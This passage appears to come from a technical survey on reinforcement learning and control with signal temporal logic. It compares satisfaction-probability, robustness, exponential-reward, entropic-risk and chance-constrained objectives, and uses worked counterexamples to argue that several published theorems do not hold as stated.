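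Tang and colleagues instead reward each step by how far the current reading is from causing a violation, and report more stable training than with robustness rewards. For this formula, that distance is the current margin, so the rewards for the last two readings are 2 and 5. However, the algorithm then maximizes the sum of margins over time, in which warm readings can offset a cold one. This sum can rank policies differently from both p and mean robustness.

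### Does the highest mean imply the highest p?

Partial credit would cost nothing if the policy with the highest mean also had the highest p. Jones and colleagues claim this in their Proposition 1, for formulas of the form "eventually ψ" and under three assumptions:

- Every state either always satisfies ψ or never does. The states that satisfy it form the target set.
- Robustness lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.
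- States deeper in the target set, or closer to it from outside, are at least as likely to exceed any given level of robustness.

Depth in the last assumption is a count of moves. A state two moves outside the target set has distance 2, and a state inside it that takes two moves to reach from outside has distance −2.

The proof starts from the earlier split of the mean into successes and failures, p·m⁺ − (1 − p)·m⁻, with a sign error in one integral. It differentiates this with respect to p and gets m⁺ + m⁻, which is positive. The paper concludes that any policy with a higher mean must have a higher p. This doesn't follow, because the derivative holds m⁺ and m⁻ constant, but both depend on the policy, since different policies reach different parts of the target set. A policy can raise the mean by increasing m⁺ enough to make up for a lower p.

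A small example meets all three assumptions and contradicts the conclusion. A robot has two moves before its deadline and starts between two targets, next to both. The left target is a single cell with a margin of +0.2. The right target is a three-by-three block of cells, with a margin of +0.2 in the outer cells and +2.0 in the centre. Cells next to a target have a margin of −0.2, and cells further away have lower margins.

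Moving left always works. Moving right takes the robot into an outer cell with probability 0.9, and its second move then takes it to the centre. With probability 0.1, a gust instead pushes it one cell further from both targets, and its second move can only return it to where it started.

| First move | Outcomes | Satisfaction probability p | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +0.2 always | 1 | 0.2 |
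| Right | +2.0 with probability 0.9, otherwise −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.78 |

Each cell is wholly inside or outside a target, the margins have fixed limits and increase with depth, and the robot never skips a cell, as the paper requires. Yet the policy with the highest mean fails one time in ten, even though another policy never fails. Proposition 1 is therefore false as stated.

How much the objectives conflict depends on the deadline. With three moves, the robot can try the right target first and, after a gust, still return and take the left one. It then succeeds on every run with a mean robustness of 1.82, the highest possible, so the same strategy maximizes both objectives. With four moves the objectives conflict again, because after a gust the robot has time for a second attempt at the centre, which raises the mean to 1.978 but leaves p at 0.99.

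The proposition holds if every success has the same margin and every failure the same depth, because mean robustness then depends only on p. Otherwise, a designer who trains on robustness because it gives partial credit should separately measure how often the resulting policy succeeds.

### Requiring a minimum margin

If the designer requires a minimum margin δ, like the drone's 0.5-metre clearance earlier, the reward is still 0 or 1, but it switches at a robustness of δ instead of zero. Learning is harder with a positive δ because fewer exploratory runs earn the reward. A negative δ makes learning easier by counting near misses as successes, so the designer could start training with one and raise it as the policy improves.

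In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li, Yin and Yin apply such a threshold to temporal robustness, which here is the number of time steps of delay that a run can absorb while still meeting the formula. They train the policy with a reward at every step. A step qualifies if the robot's recent history satisfies the inner formula under every delay up to δ. For "eventually" formulas, a qualifying step earns e^β and any other step earns 1, where β is a positive constant. If N of the T + 1 steps in a run qualify, the total is

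(T + 1) + N·(e^β − 1)

Whatever the value of β, maximizing the expected total means maximizing the expected number of qualifying steps, not the probability that at least one step qualifies. A policy that qualifies at ten steps on half its runs and at none on the rest averages five qualifying steps, so it beats a policy that qualifies exactly once on every run. β does not affect which policy is best, although Wang and colleagues state that the trained policy converges to the intended one as β grows. The corresponding reward for "always" formulas also effectively counts qualifying steps.

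The count may explain some of the simulated warehouse robot's behaviour in the experiments. One task was to reach a storage area within a time limit and stay for 2 steps, but the trained robot stayed there until the end. The other task was to patrol two loading stations, visiting both every 3 steps. A patrol that meets this requirement at all but one step receives nearly the full reward but still violates the formula.

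They compared the threshold objective with a second one, the mean of the lowest spatial robustness under any delay up to δ. Each policy trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results come from 1,000 simulated runs:

| Task | Training objective | Runs that meet the formula | Runs that also tolerate the delay δ | Mean ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and stay (δ = 2) | Threshold | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.994 |
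| Reach and stay (δ = 2) | Robustness under delay | 0.957 | 0.950 | 1.274 |
| Patrol (δ = 1) | Threshold | 0.648 | 0.550 | 0.043 |
| Patrol (δ = 1) | Robustness under delay | 0.657 | 0.568 | 0.079 |

The differences in success rate are small enough to be due to chance. The robustness objective raised mean ρ by 28 percent on the first task, where it drove the robot to the centre of the storage area. Wang and colleagues also observed faster learning with it on the patrol. They had expected this because an agent that learns from satisfaction alone gets the minimum reward until it reaches a satisfying state, which reduces learning to a Monte Carlo search.

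### Rewarding progress with reward machines

An agent learning to satisfy a task can receive rewards before the task ends. A reward machine is a small state machine that runs alongside the environment, tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached, and gives a reward when the stage changes. The agent observes the machine's state, so it does not need to store its whole history.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas to trigger a reward machine's changes of stage. One of their test environments requires an agent to pick up a key and then open a door, and the environment itself gives no reward until the door opens. A reward machine can also reward the agent for picking up the key. They recommend formulas over short time windows as triggers, because the robustness of a formula that spans the whole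 episode is uninformative until the end. Their machines can also end an episode when an STL formula detects that the agent is stuck.

The designer sets these stage rewards by hand, and a poor choice can favour a policy with a lower p. Suppose the key and the door each give a reward of 1. An agent that always gets the key but opens the door only half the time averages 1.5 per run. An agent that gets the key on 70 percent of runs and then always opens the door averages 1.4, although it completes the task more often.

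In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) derive the rewards from the formula instead. They maximize satisfaction probability because maximizing mean robustness may favour policies that do very well on a few runs and often violate the formula. Their method translates the formula into an automaton with a clock, whose locations record which requirements are still pending and for how long. Some locations are accepting, meaning that the run is on course to satisfy the formula. The agent receives a small reward for each step spent in an accepting location. For an "always" requirement, it therefore receives rewards from the start until it breaks the requirement.

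When a formula joins several requirements, the machine tracks each on a separate branch and averages their rewards. This is another form of partial credit, since a run that meets one of two requirements can earn about half the full return while violating the formula. The paper describes the expected return as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, but because of such runs, the expected return can exceed that probability. The paper does prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

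The machine can also give some credit for margin, by treating each predicate as if the agent observed it through noise. In the paper's worked example, the probability that a predicate with margin z holds is

h(z) = 0.5 + z, cut off at 0 and 1

The agent there must reach the region between 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves, return within 1 time unit. At position 3.1, the margin is 0.1, so the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the agent being inside the region. Half of the remaining 0.4 moves to a branch that waits for the agent's return, and the reward for that step falls from 0.1 to 0.08.

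For a single predicate checked once, the expected value of h is 0.5 plus the mean of ρ clipped to ±0.5. Applying h to the drone's ρ in metres gives scores of 0.880 for A, 0.594 for B and 0.972 for C, so C ranks first, as it did with that clip. Noise of this kind turns the step at zero into a ramp. An algorithm then has a slope to follow near the border, and the value of a wide margin is still limited.

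Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a robotic hand. In each, a position x had to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. At every step, the comparison methods received the robustness of the run so far as a reward. Their memory was either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or a recurrent neural network.

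On the easier formula, the reward machines quickly reached a success rate of 1 and outperformed the other methods in every environment except Fetch, a robotic arm, where the others were competitive. On the harder formula, the other methods did much worse, while the reward machines stayed at or near the best possible success rate.

One variant of the reward machine used only whether each predicate held, not the margins. Its success rate was generally close to that of the full version, though its robustness was lower. In these tasks, the agent could therefore learn to satisfy the formula from yes-or-no information if it received that information during the run and remembered its progress.

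This is nearly the reverse of the 2015 repeated-visit experiment, where training on robustness succeeded and training on satisfaction failed. However, the reward machines differ from the methods they outperformed in both memory and reward, so the experiments do not separate the two effects. Giving the robustness learner the same automaton memory would show how much of the gain comes from the reward.

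## What do exponential rewards for robustness optimize?

Jones and colleagues adapted the Q-learning algorithm to robustness, which is a maximum or minimum over time rather than a sum of rewards. A year later, Aksaray and colleagues kept standard Q-learning and changed the rewards to exponentials of robustness, which a learner can add up step by step. They claim that the resulting policies come close to maximizing mean robustness or the satisfaction probability p. Their argument contains an error, and the rewards instead optimize a risk-seeking objective, a risk-averse objective or a count of steps, depending on the formula and the version.

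### From a maximum over time to a reward at each step

Let ρ_t be the robustness of the inner formula over the recent history that ends at step t, and let n be the number of such steps in a run. An "eventually" formula takes the largest ρ_t and an "always" formula takes the smallest. Both have a smooth approximation called log-sum-exp:

max ρ_t ≈ (1/β) · log Σ exp(βρ_t)

min ρ_t ≈ −(1/β) · log Σ exp(−βρ_t)

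Here β is a positive constant. The exponential makes one term dominate the sum, and the logarithm recovers the margin in that term. The first approximation is never too low and the second is never too high, and neither is off by more than log(n)/β. For the chemical plant trace with margins 1, 3, 2, 1 and 4, the true minimum is 1. The second approximation gives 0.06 with β = 1 and 0.99 with β = 50.

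The logarithm still stands in the way, because the log of a sum does not split into one reward per step. Aksaray and colleagues therefore drop it, along with the factor 1/β. They argue that the logarithm is strictly increasing, so removing it cannot change which policy is best. What remains is a plain sum, and each term becomes the reward for one step:

| Intended objective | Reward for "eventually" | Reward for "always" |
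|---|---|---|
| Mean robustness | exp(βρ_t) | −exp(−βρ_t) |
| Satisfaction probability | exp(β·I_t) | −exp(−β·I_t) |

I_t is 1 if the inner formula holds at step t and 0 otherwise. According to the paper's main theorem, each trained policy falls short of the best possible value of its objective by at most log(n)/β. With n = 13 steps and β = 50, this bound would be about 0.05.

### Why dropping the logarithm changes the best policy

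A strictly increasing function preserves the order of any two numbers, but applying it before averaging can change which average is higher. Let g be the total reward of a run. Suppose one policy always gives g = 10, while another gives 1 or 50 with equal probability. The second policy has the higher average g, 25.5 against 10. But the average of log₁₀ g is 1 for the first policy and about 0.85 for the second, so the first is better if the objective keeps the logarithm.

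The proof also applies the log(n)/β bound to the sum, although the bound holds only for the smooth approximation, which takes the logarithm of the sum and divides it by β. With the 0/1 reward for "eventually", every step earns at least 1, so a 13-step run totals at least 13, but the proof's inequality implies an average total of at most 1.05.

The theorem would be correct for a policy that maximizes the average of the full log-sum-exp expression. But that objective can't be split into a separate reward for each step, which is why the logarithm was dropped.

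Dropping the logarithm does no harm when the system has no randomness, because each input signal produces one trajectory and there is no average over outcomes. The log-sum-exp error remains. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the closely related reward exp(−ρ_t) − 1 to look for inputs that make a simulated system of this kind violate an "always" formula. They tested the method on a model of a car's automatic transmission, with throttle and brake as inputs. For the requirement that speed always stay below a limit, one of their two learning algorithms found a violation within 200 simulations in all 20 attempts, and the other did so in 13. Two standard search methods, simulated annealing and cross-entropy, never found one.

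### Seeking risk with "eventually", avoiding it with "always"

When outcomes are random, the shape of the reward determines how a learner treats risk. The reward exp(βρ) gets steeper as ρ rises, so a chance of a very high margin can outweigh many failures, whereas −exp(−βρ) gets steeper as ρ falls, so deep failures dominate the expected reward. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) describes the same effect for exponential utilities in general, where the sign of the exponent determines whether the learner favours or avoids variable returns.

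The drone's formula is an "always" formula, so its reward is −exp(−βρ). If we treat each flight as a single step with margin ρ, the average penalty exp(−βρ) at β = 1 is 0.45 for A, 0.58 for C and 4.9 for B, so A ranks first. At β = 5, it is 0.16 for C, 17.8 for A and about 10¹¹ for B, so C ranks first. C overtakes A at a β of about 1.3.

That value is per metre. If the engineer measures the margins in feet and keeps β = 1, this has the same effect as using β = 3.28 with metres, and C replaces A. Mean robustness gives the same ranking in either unit.

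The theorem also fails for flights with many steps. If the lowest margin in a flight of n steps is ρ, the total penalty lies between exp(−βρ) and n exp(−βρ). With β = 50 and 100 steps, C's average penalty is below 10⁵ and A's is above 10²⁰. The learner therefore selects C, although C's mean robustness is 1.07 metres lower than A's and the theorem allows a loss of at most 0.09 metres.

C is arguably the more sensible choice, so the error happens to help here. With "eventually", the error has the opposite effect. Suppose the same margins came from a task in which the drone must at some moment get well inside a delivery zone. With β = 50, the average of exp(βρ) is about 2 × 10⁴³ for A, 10¹³ for C and 147 for B. A would still rank first if it reached its margin of +2.0 only once in 10³⁰ flights and failed on all the others, although its p would then be practically zero and its mean robustness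 about −1.

Aksaray and colleagues suggest that making β arbitrarily large would close the gap, though it would slow learning. A larger β makes log-sum-exp more accurate on each run, but it also makes the average depend more on extreme runs. A very small β doesn't give the mean either, because exp(−βρ_t) is then nearly 1 − βρ_t and the learner maximizes the sum of the margins over time, in which good steps make up for bad ones. So in general, no choice of β turns these rewards into mean robustness.

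### The 0/1 version counts steps

The rewards intended for satisfaction probability take only two values. For "always", a violating step earns −1 and any other step earns −exp(−β), which is almost zero at β = 50. If V of the n steps violate the inner formula, the total is

−n·exp(−β) − V·(1 − exp(−β))

Because the first term is the same for every run, the best policy for every value of β is the one with the smallest expected number of violating steps. The "eventually" version similarly rewards the number of qualifying steps.

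A policy can have few violating steps on average and still fail on every run. Suppose one policy violates the formula at exactly one step on every run, so p = 0 and V = 1. Another has no violations on 70 percent of runs and five violating steps on the other 30 percent, so p = 0.7 and V averages 1.5. The reward ranks the first policy higher because its average V is lower. Choosing it lowers p by 0.7, although the claimed limit on this loss is about 0.05 for n = 13 and β = 50. If the logarithm were kept, the first policy would score about 0 and the second about 0.65, so the second would rank higher.

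The count does carry some information about p. A failed run has at least one violating step and at most n, so

E[V]/n ≤ 1 − p ≤ E[V]

If training brings the expected number of violating steps, E[V], down to 0.05, the policy satisfies the formula on at least 95 percent of runs. If some policy can satisfy the formula every time, maximizing the reward produces such a policy, because only those have E[V] = 0. The conflict arises when some failure is unavoidable and the learner must choose between frequent short violations and rare long ones.

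Later work has nevertheless reused both the rewards and the argument. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, replace the stored history with a few flags that record how recently the agent met each part of the formula, which greatly reduces the number of states. Their appendix drops the logarithm for the same reason as before. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, restate dropping the logarithm as an equivalence for a system with random noise. They use the 0/1 rewards as a constraint while the learner minimizes another quantity, such as fuel use. A limit on the expected total of these rewards restricts the number of violating steps, which is not the same as restricting the probability of failure.

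Rewarding each run only once fixes this problem. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) adds a flag to the state that equals 1 at the end of a run if and only if the run satisfied the whole formula. A final reward equal to this flag has an expected value of p, the satisfaction probability, and doesn't require an exponential or β.

A similar method works for mean robustness. For an "always" formula, the first reward is the first margin, and each later reward is the change in the lowest margin so far. These rewards add up to exactly ρ, but the learner's state must also include the lowest margin so far and the time remaining.

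### What the 2016 experiments measured

Aksaray and colleagues tested their rewards on a simulated agent that moves on a grid. At each step it picks one of eight directions or stays put. A chosen move succeeds with probability 0.93, and otherwise the agent drifts to one of a few other cells, each with probability 0.023. Both tasks used β = 50 and a discount factor of 0.9999.

In the reachability task, the agent started at (1.5, 1.5) on a six-by-six grid and had to get above 4 in both coordinates within 7 steps. Training took 1,700 episodes, and the figures come from 1,000 test runs. In the repeated-visit task, on a four-by-four grid, the agent had to visit two diagonally adjacent cells in every 2-unit window for 12 units. That policy was trained for 2,000 episodes and tested in 500 runs.

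| Task | Reward | Satisfaction probability p | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 0/1 | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| Reachability | Robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Repeated visits | 0/1 | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| Repeated visits | Robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

The reachability task could not reveal that exp(βρ) encourages risk-taking. The agent is always at the centre of a cell, so a successful run has a margin of either 0.5 or, in the far corner, 1.5. The corner is one diagonal move beyond the nearest target cell, and the agent has 7 steps for a route that needs 4, so it can satisfy the formula and then continue to the corner without risking that success. The mean of 1.497 indicates that the policy trained on robustness reached the corner on nearly every run.

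In the repeated-visit task, the higher mean must come from fewer or shallower failures, because each region is a single cell and every successful run therefore has a margin of exactly 0.5. The reported figures imply that failures were both fewer and shallower after training on robustness. Failed runs had an average ρ of about −0.72, compared with about −1.05 after training on the 0/1 reward.

The difference between p = 0.732 and p = 0.936 is about nine times its standard error, so it is not due to sampling error in the 500 test runs. Aksaray and colleagues attribute it to the partial credit that robustness gives to near misses. But the paper reports only one trained policy per reward, which is a reason for caution, and the training schedule is another.

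Q-learning moves each estimate a fraction α_k, the step size, of the way towards a new value. The paper's convergence theorem requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that later updates can still correct the estimates, and their squares to have a finite sum. The experiments used α_k = 0.95^k, which violates the first condition because the step sizes add up to only 19. If k counts episodes, as in the paper's algorithm, the step sizes after episode 100 add up to about 0.11. An estimate first updated after that point, and then once per episode, can therefore cover at most about 11 percent of the distance to a fixed target.

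The repeated-visit task has 676 possible histories and nine actions, so there are 6,084 estimates to learn. The first 100 episodes contain at most about 1,400 updates. Most estimates therefore had little chance to approach their correct values in the remaining 1,900 episodes. This affects learning with both rewards, but it probably hurts more with the 0/1 reward, because useful information tends to arrive later.

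More episodes would hardly help under this schedule. Venkataraman and colleagues used the same step sizes and 0/1 reward for a similar repeated-visit task on a larger grid. After 10,000 episodes, p was 0.679. It rose to 0.843 when the agent had 5 time units instead of 2 to make both visits, which suggests the short window was part of the difficulty.

*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* kept β = 50 but stopped the step size from falling below 0.0001, so that learning continued. In its patrol task, the two versions had practically equal success rates. The paper also changed the objectives to require tolerance to delay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the step size. Still, the result suggests that the large gap found in 2016 is not a general property of the two rewards.

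Wang and colleagues' explanation for the similarity is only partly right. They attribute it to the size of β, which makes exp(βx) huge for positive x and close to zero for negative x, so the robustness reward behaves much like a 0/1 reward. But at β = 50, a margin of 1.5 earns e⁵⁰ times as much as a margin of 0.5, or about 5 × 10²¹ times. They also report that the central cell of their target area had a far higher reward than the others and that the agent took a long time to find it.

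The measured values of p and mean robustness come from simulated runs of finished policies, so they are valid whatever the rewards optimize. In the repeated-visit task, the robustness reward produced the better policy by both measures after equal training. The experiment does not show that maximizing mean robustness raises p, because the learner was not maximizing mean robustness.

### Choosing an exponential reward on purpose

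A designer may want a controller that avoids deep failures, and an exponential reward is an established way to get one. Its usual form is the entropic risk measure, which in terms of robustness is

(−1/β) · log E[exp(−βρ)]

The logarithm here is outside the average, so it acts on a single number per policy, and dropping it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Maximizing this quantity is therefore the same as maximizing the average of −exp(−βρ).

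*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, a paper of 2026, uses the same sign convention, in which a positive β avoids risk, a negative β seeks it, and the limit at zero is the mean. At the other end, as *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025) notes for costs, the measure approaches the worst outcome. For the three drone policies, in metres:

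| β | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (mean) | 1.64 | 0.04 | 0.57 | A |
| 1 | 0.81 | −1.60 | 0.55 | A |
| 5 | −0.58 | −5.08 | 0.37 | C |
| 50 | −0.96 | −5.91 | −0.14 | C |
| very large (worst outcome) | −1 | −6 | −0.2 | C |

The 2016 theorem becomes true if entropic risk replaces mean robustness. For "always" formulas, the average total of the step penalties exp(−βρ_t) lies between the average of exp(−βρ) and n times that average. Taking logarithms and dividing by β makes these bounds differ by log(n)/β, so a policy that maximizes the sum of the step rewards −exp(−βρ_t) is within log(n)/β of the best possible entropic value. The same holds for "eventually" formulas with the risk-seeking version, (1/β)·log E[exp(βρ)].

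For small β, entropic risk is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) gives this approximation in slightly different notation, with the condition that β times the variance be small. For B at β = 1, the approximation gives −0.15, far from the true value of −1.60, because B's rare failures are much deeper than you would expect from its variance.

The distance over which the penalty doubles, log(2)/β, is a more practical guide to choosing β. At β = 1, a failure counts twice as much as one 0.69 metres shallower. At β = 5 the doubling distance is 14 centimetres, and at β = 50 it is 1.4 centimetres. Few operators would say that 1.4 centimetres of extra depth doubles the harm, so the β that makes log-sum-exp accurate is probably far too large to represent their preferences.

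Entropic risk gives no special role to the satisfaction threshold. Adding 1 metre to every margin raises every policy's value by 1 metre and leaves the ranking unchanged, even if it turns many failures into successes. B has the highest p, yet it ranks last at every β in the table. A good score does guarantee something about p, because exp(−βρ) is at least 1 whenever ρ is zero or negative. Hence

p ≥ 1 − E[exp(−βρ)]

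For C at β = 5, this guarantees that p is at least 0.84, and the true value is 0.96. For A at the same β, it guarantees nothing because the average penalty is above 1.

*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) reports that entropic risk has been problematic in practice and that the exponential can cause numerical trouble. In the repeated-visit task with β = 50, for example, the penalty is about 7 × 10¹⁰ for missing a region by one cell and about 4 × 10³² for missing it by two. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding the smaller penalty to the larger does not change the stored number.

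Estimates from simulation can also be misleading. A sample of 100 flights of B has a 37 percent chance of including no failures, in which case the estimated entropic value at β = 5 is +0.1 instead of −5.08.

A designer who finds a probability easier to choose than β can use entropic value-at-risk, which is the tightest bound at a given probability level over all choices of the exponent. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) includes it among the measures it considers for STL violations.

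## What does a chance constraint guarantee?

Choosing β for an exponential reward means deciding how fast harm grows with the depth of a failure. Many designers would rather state an acceptable failure rate. A chance constraint does this by requiring the satisfaction probability p to be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. The designer can then optimize something else, such as mean robustness:

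maximize E[ρ] subject to p ≥ 1 − δ

The objective can also be a cost to minimize, such as energy.

For the drone, a floor of 0.95 on p again leaves B and C, and C is the better of the two because its mean is higher. A floor of 0.98 leaves only B. With a floor above 0.99, no policy qualifies.

### Spending the failure allowance

Once a controller meets the floor, it gains nothing from a higher p. If more failures buy a better objective, the best controller uses up the whole allowance. Suppose the drone may pick one of its policies at random before each flight:

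| Floor on p | Best single policy | Best random mix | Mean of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | C, mean 0.568 | A on 1 flight in 8, otherwise C | 0.702 |
| 0.98 | B, mean 0.039 | C on 1 flight in 3, otherwise B | 0.215 |

In both mixes p is exactly equal to the floor.

The constraint also doesn't limit how bad the allowed failures are. With a floor of 0.95, C would still beat B if C's failures went 13 metres into the zone instead of 0.2. The mean at least falls as failures get deeper. If the objective is energy alone, a drone that has entered the zone gains nothing by leaving it, because the flight counts as a failure either way. Similarly, a heating controller with δ = 0.05 would save the most by using its allowed failures on the coldest days, when heating costs most. A constraint on conditional value-at-risk, the average robustness of the worst runs, is a stricter substitute that also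 limits depth.

### Each step or the whole run

Some methods constrain each predicate at each time step instead of the whole formula. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015) do this in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, using a language they call probabilistic STL. Their robots move predictably, but their surroundings are uncertain. For example, a quadrotor uses sensor data to learn where a ceiling is, through a classifier with normally distributed weights. A predicate counts as true at a time step if it holds with probability above 1 − ε. The operators "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" then combine these truth values as in ordinary STL.

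"Always outside the zone" then means that at every step the drone is outside with a probability of, say, 0.99. The probability of a whole flight without a violation can be much lower. Over 20 steps it depends on how the failures are related:

| Failures at different steps | Probability that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| never occur on the same flight | 0.80 |
| are independent | 0.818 |
| always occur on the same flights | 0.99 |

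Jha and Raman, in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Autonomous Vehicle Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, apply the probability to combinations of predicates at one moment, so a single δ bounds the probability that a car near several obstacles hits any of them at that moment. They keep the temporal operators outside the probability because perception gathers information about one instant at a time. Their language, chance-constrained temporal logic, therefore also does not specify the probability of a safe trip.

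Farahani and colleagues constrain the whole formula, as in the problem for the drone above.

| Formulation | Where the probability enters | Objective | Main theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and Kapoor | each predicate at each step | a cost chosen by the designer | the problem is convex if the formula uses only "and" and "always" |
| Jha and Raman | each combination of predicates at one moment | a quadratic cost | any plan that meets the simplified constraints meets the original ones |
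| Farahani and colleagues | the whole formula | mean robustness and control effort | p is at least 1 − δ if every replanning problem has a solution |

In a convex problem, every local optimum is global, so a solver can reliably find the best plan. The convexity theorem also requires a convex cost and linear dynamics, and Sadigh and Kapoor relinearize the dynamics at every step.

*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic (2015)*, which proposes another such language, considers mean robustness as an alternative but notes that the minima and maxima in ρ make the mean hard to calculate analytically.

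### Dividing δ among the steps

A constraint on the whole formula is hard to evaluate directly, so planners usually break it into constraints on single predicates. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, makes this possible. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that each step fails:

P(some step fails) ≤ P(step 1 fails) + … + P(step N fails)

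For an "always" formula over 20 steps with δ = 0.05, the planner can limit each step's failure probability to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The whole run then fails with probability at most 0.05, whether or not failures at different steps are independent.

If the steps fail independently, the bound is nearly tight, since the probability that all 20 steps succeed is 0.9975²⁰, or about 0.951. But if one strong wind causes all the failures on a flight, the same 0.25 percent of flights fail at every step. The drone then fails 20 times less often than the designer allowed and keeps a wider margin than it needs.

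### From a probability to a margin

If the disturbances are normally distributed, the planner can replace each single-predicate constraint with one that contains no probability. Suppose the no-fly zone has a straight border and the drone passes closest to it at step 16. At each step, wind moves the drone towards or away from the border by a random distance with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 metres. The movements are independent, so their variances add, and the total movement by step 16 has standard deviation s = 0.05 × √16 = 0.2 metres.

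1. The actual clearance is the planned clearance m plus a normal error with standard deviation s.
2. The probability that it is positive is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the share of a bell curve used earlier.
3. Since Φ is increasing, this probability is at least 1 − δ exactly when m ≥ s·Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).
4. For δ = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the planned clearance must be at least 0.33 metres.

For a general linear predicate a·x + b ≥ 0, the same steps apply with m as the mean of a·x + b and s = √(aᵀΣa), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the state. In a linear system, planned inputs change m but not s, so the planner can calculate the margin in advance and solve a problem with linear constraints.

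If step 16's share of the allowed failure probability is only 0.0025, the factor rises from 1.645 to 2.81 and the margin from 0.33 to 0.56 metres. If errors of this size were independent at all 20 steps, the exact margin would be smaller by less than 2 millimetres. If a single map error shifted every step by the same amount, 0.33 metres would be enough.

An uneven division can recover much of this loss. If the drone is far from the border at the other 19 steps, they can share 0.001, which leaves 0.049 for step 16 and brings its margin back to 0.33 metres. Jha and Raman divide the allowance equally but note that better divisions exist. The journal version, *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman, Sadigh and colleagues, 2018), adds a way to distribute risk that yields plans with better objective values without increasing the overall risk.

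When the uncertainty is about the border, as in Sadigh and Kapoor's work, s depends on the drone's position. The required margin then changes along the path, but the constraint is still convex if the allowed failure probability is at most 0.5.

### "Or", "eventually" and "not"

Putting the probability on each predicate makes "always" easier to satisfy but "or" harder. Sadigh and Kapoor test a car that turns right at a red light while another car approaches. At every step, their formula requires the other car to be clear on one of four sides, and that side must be clear with probability at least 0.8. Suppose the other car is clear ahead with probability 0.45 and clear behind with probability 0.45. The cars avoid each other with probability 0.9, but the plan violates the formula because no single side reaches 0.8.

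Jha and Raman put "or" inside the probability, so their language accepts this plan, but their solver rejects it. The solver gives each alternative a variable that is 0 or 1, and a large constant M that switches the alternative off when its variable is 1. At least one alternative must remain on. Because the planner sets these variables before the outcome is known, one side must again be clear with high probability by itself. This makes the solver's condition sufficient for the original constraint but not necessary, although Jha and Raman describe the step as an equivalence. The resulting plans still meet the original constraint, but the solver misses some acceptable ones.

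"Eventually" is an "or" over time, and a planner can handle it by choosing one step and requiring the condition to hold there with probability 1 − δ. Farahani and colleagues split it into separate events, in which the condition first holds at step 0, first holds at step 1, and so on, and give each event an equal share of the required probability. With two steps and a target of 0.95, the condition must hold at step 0 with probability at least 0.475 and first hold at step 1 with probability at least 0.475. The second event requires the condition to fail at step 0 and hold at step 1. Their rule for "and" divides the allowed failure probability of 0.525 equally between these two requirements, so the condition can hold at step 0 with probability at most 0.2625. No controller can satisfy both limits on step 0. Requiring the condition at one chosen step with the full probability avoids this contradiction.

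Denying that an event has probability at least 1 − δ is different from requiring the opposite event with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose δ is 0.1 and a robot is inside a region with probability 0.5. "Inside with probability at least 0.9" is then false, but so is "outside with probability at least 0.9". This contradicts Jha and Raman's first theorem, which treats the denial and the requirement as equivalent for δ below 0.5. A designer who wants the robot outside should require the second statement directly, because denying the first would still allow the robot to be inside with probability 0.89.

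### Replanning during the run

A plan fixed in advance needs wide margins because errors accumulate. In the drone example, the standard deviation reaches 0.2 metres by step 16. If the drone measures its position at step 15 and replans, only one step of wind remains uncertain, so the standard deviation is 0.05 metres and the margin for δ = 0.05 is 8 centimetres.

Farahani and colleagues use a controller that plans inputs for all N steps, applies the first, observes the new state, and plans again for the remaining N − 1 steps. They call the method shrinking-horizon model predictive control because the end of the run stays fixed. Each plan must satisfy the whole formula with probability at least 1 − δ/N, given what has happened so far.

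The theorem follows from adding up the N allowances: the run fails with probability at most δ, provided every planning problem has a solution. Under the same assumption, the stronger bound δ/N also holds for the whole run, because the probability of failure remaining when the controller chooses its last input is at most δ/N.

The assumption is strong, though, because with normally distributed noise, some runs violate an "always" formula early, and after that no input can meet the constraint. Over all runs, the probability of failure is at most δ/N plus the probability that some planning problem has no solution.

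In their test, a controller had to keep a room above a reference temperature whenever it was occupied, over 24 half-hour steps with δ = 0.1. Every planning problem in 200 simulated runs had a solution, and no run violated the formula. With 95 percent confidence, p is therefore at least 0.985, well above the required 0.9. Much of the allowed violation probability goes unused because the method divides δ twice, first among the 24 plans and then among the steps within each plan. If the room were occupied throughout, the first plan would need margins of about 3.6 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 if δ were divided only once, among the steps.

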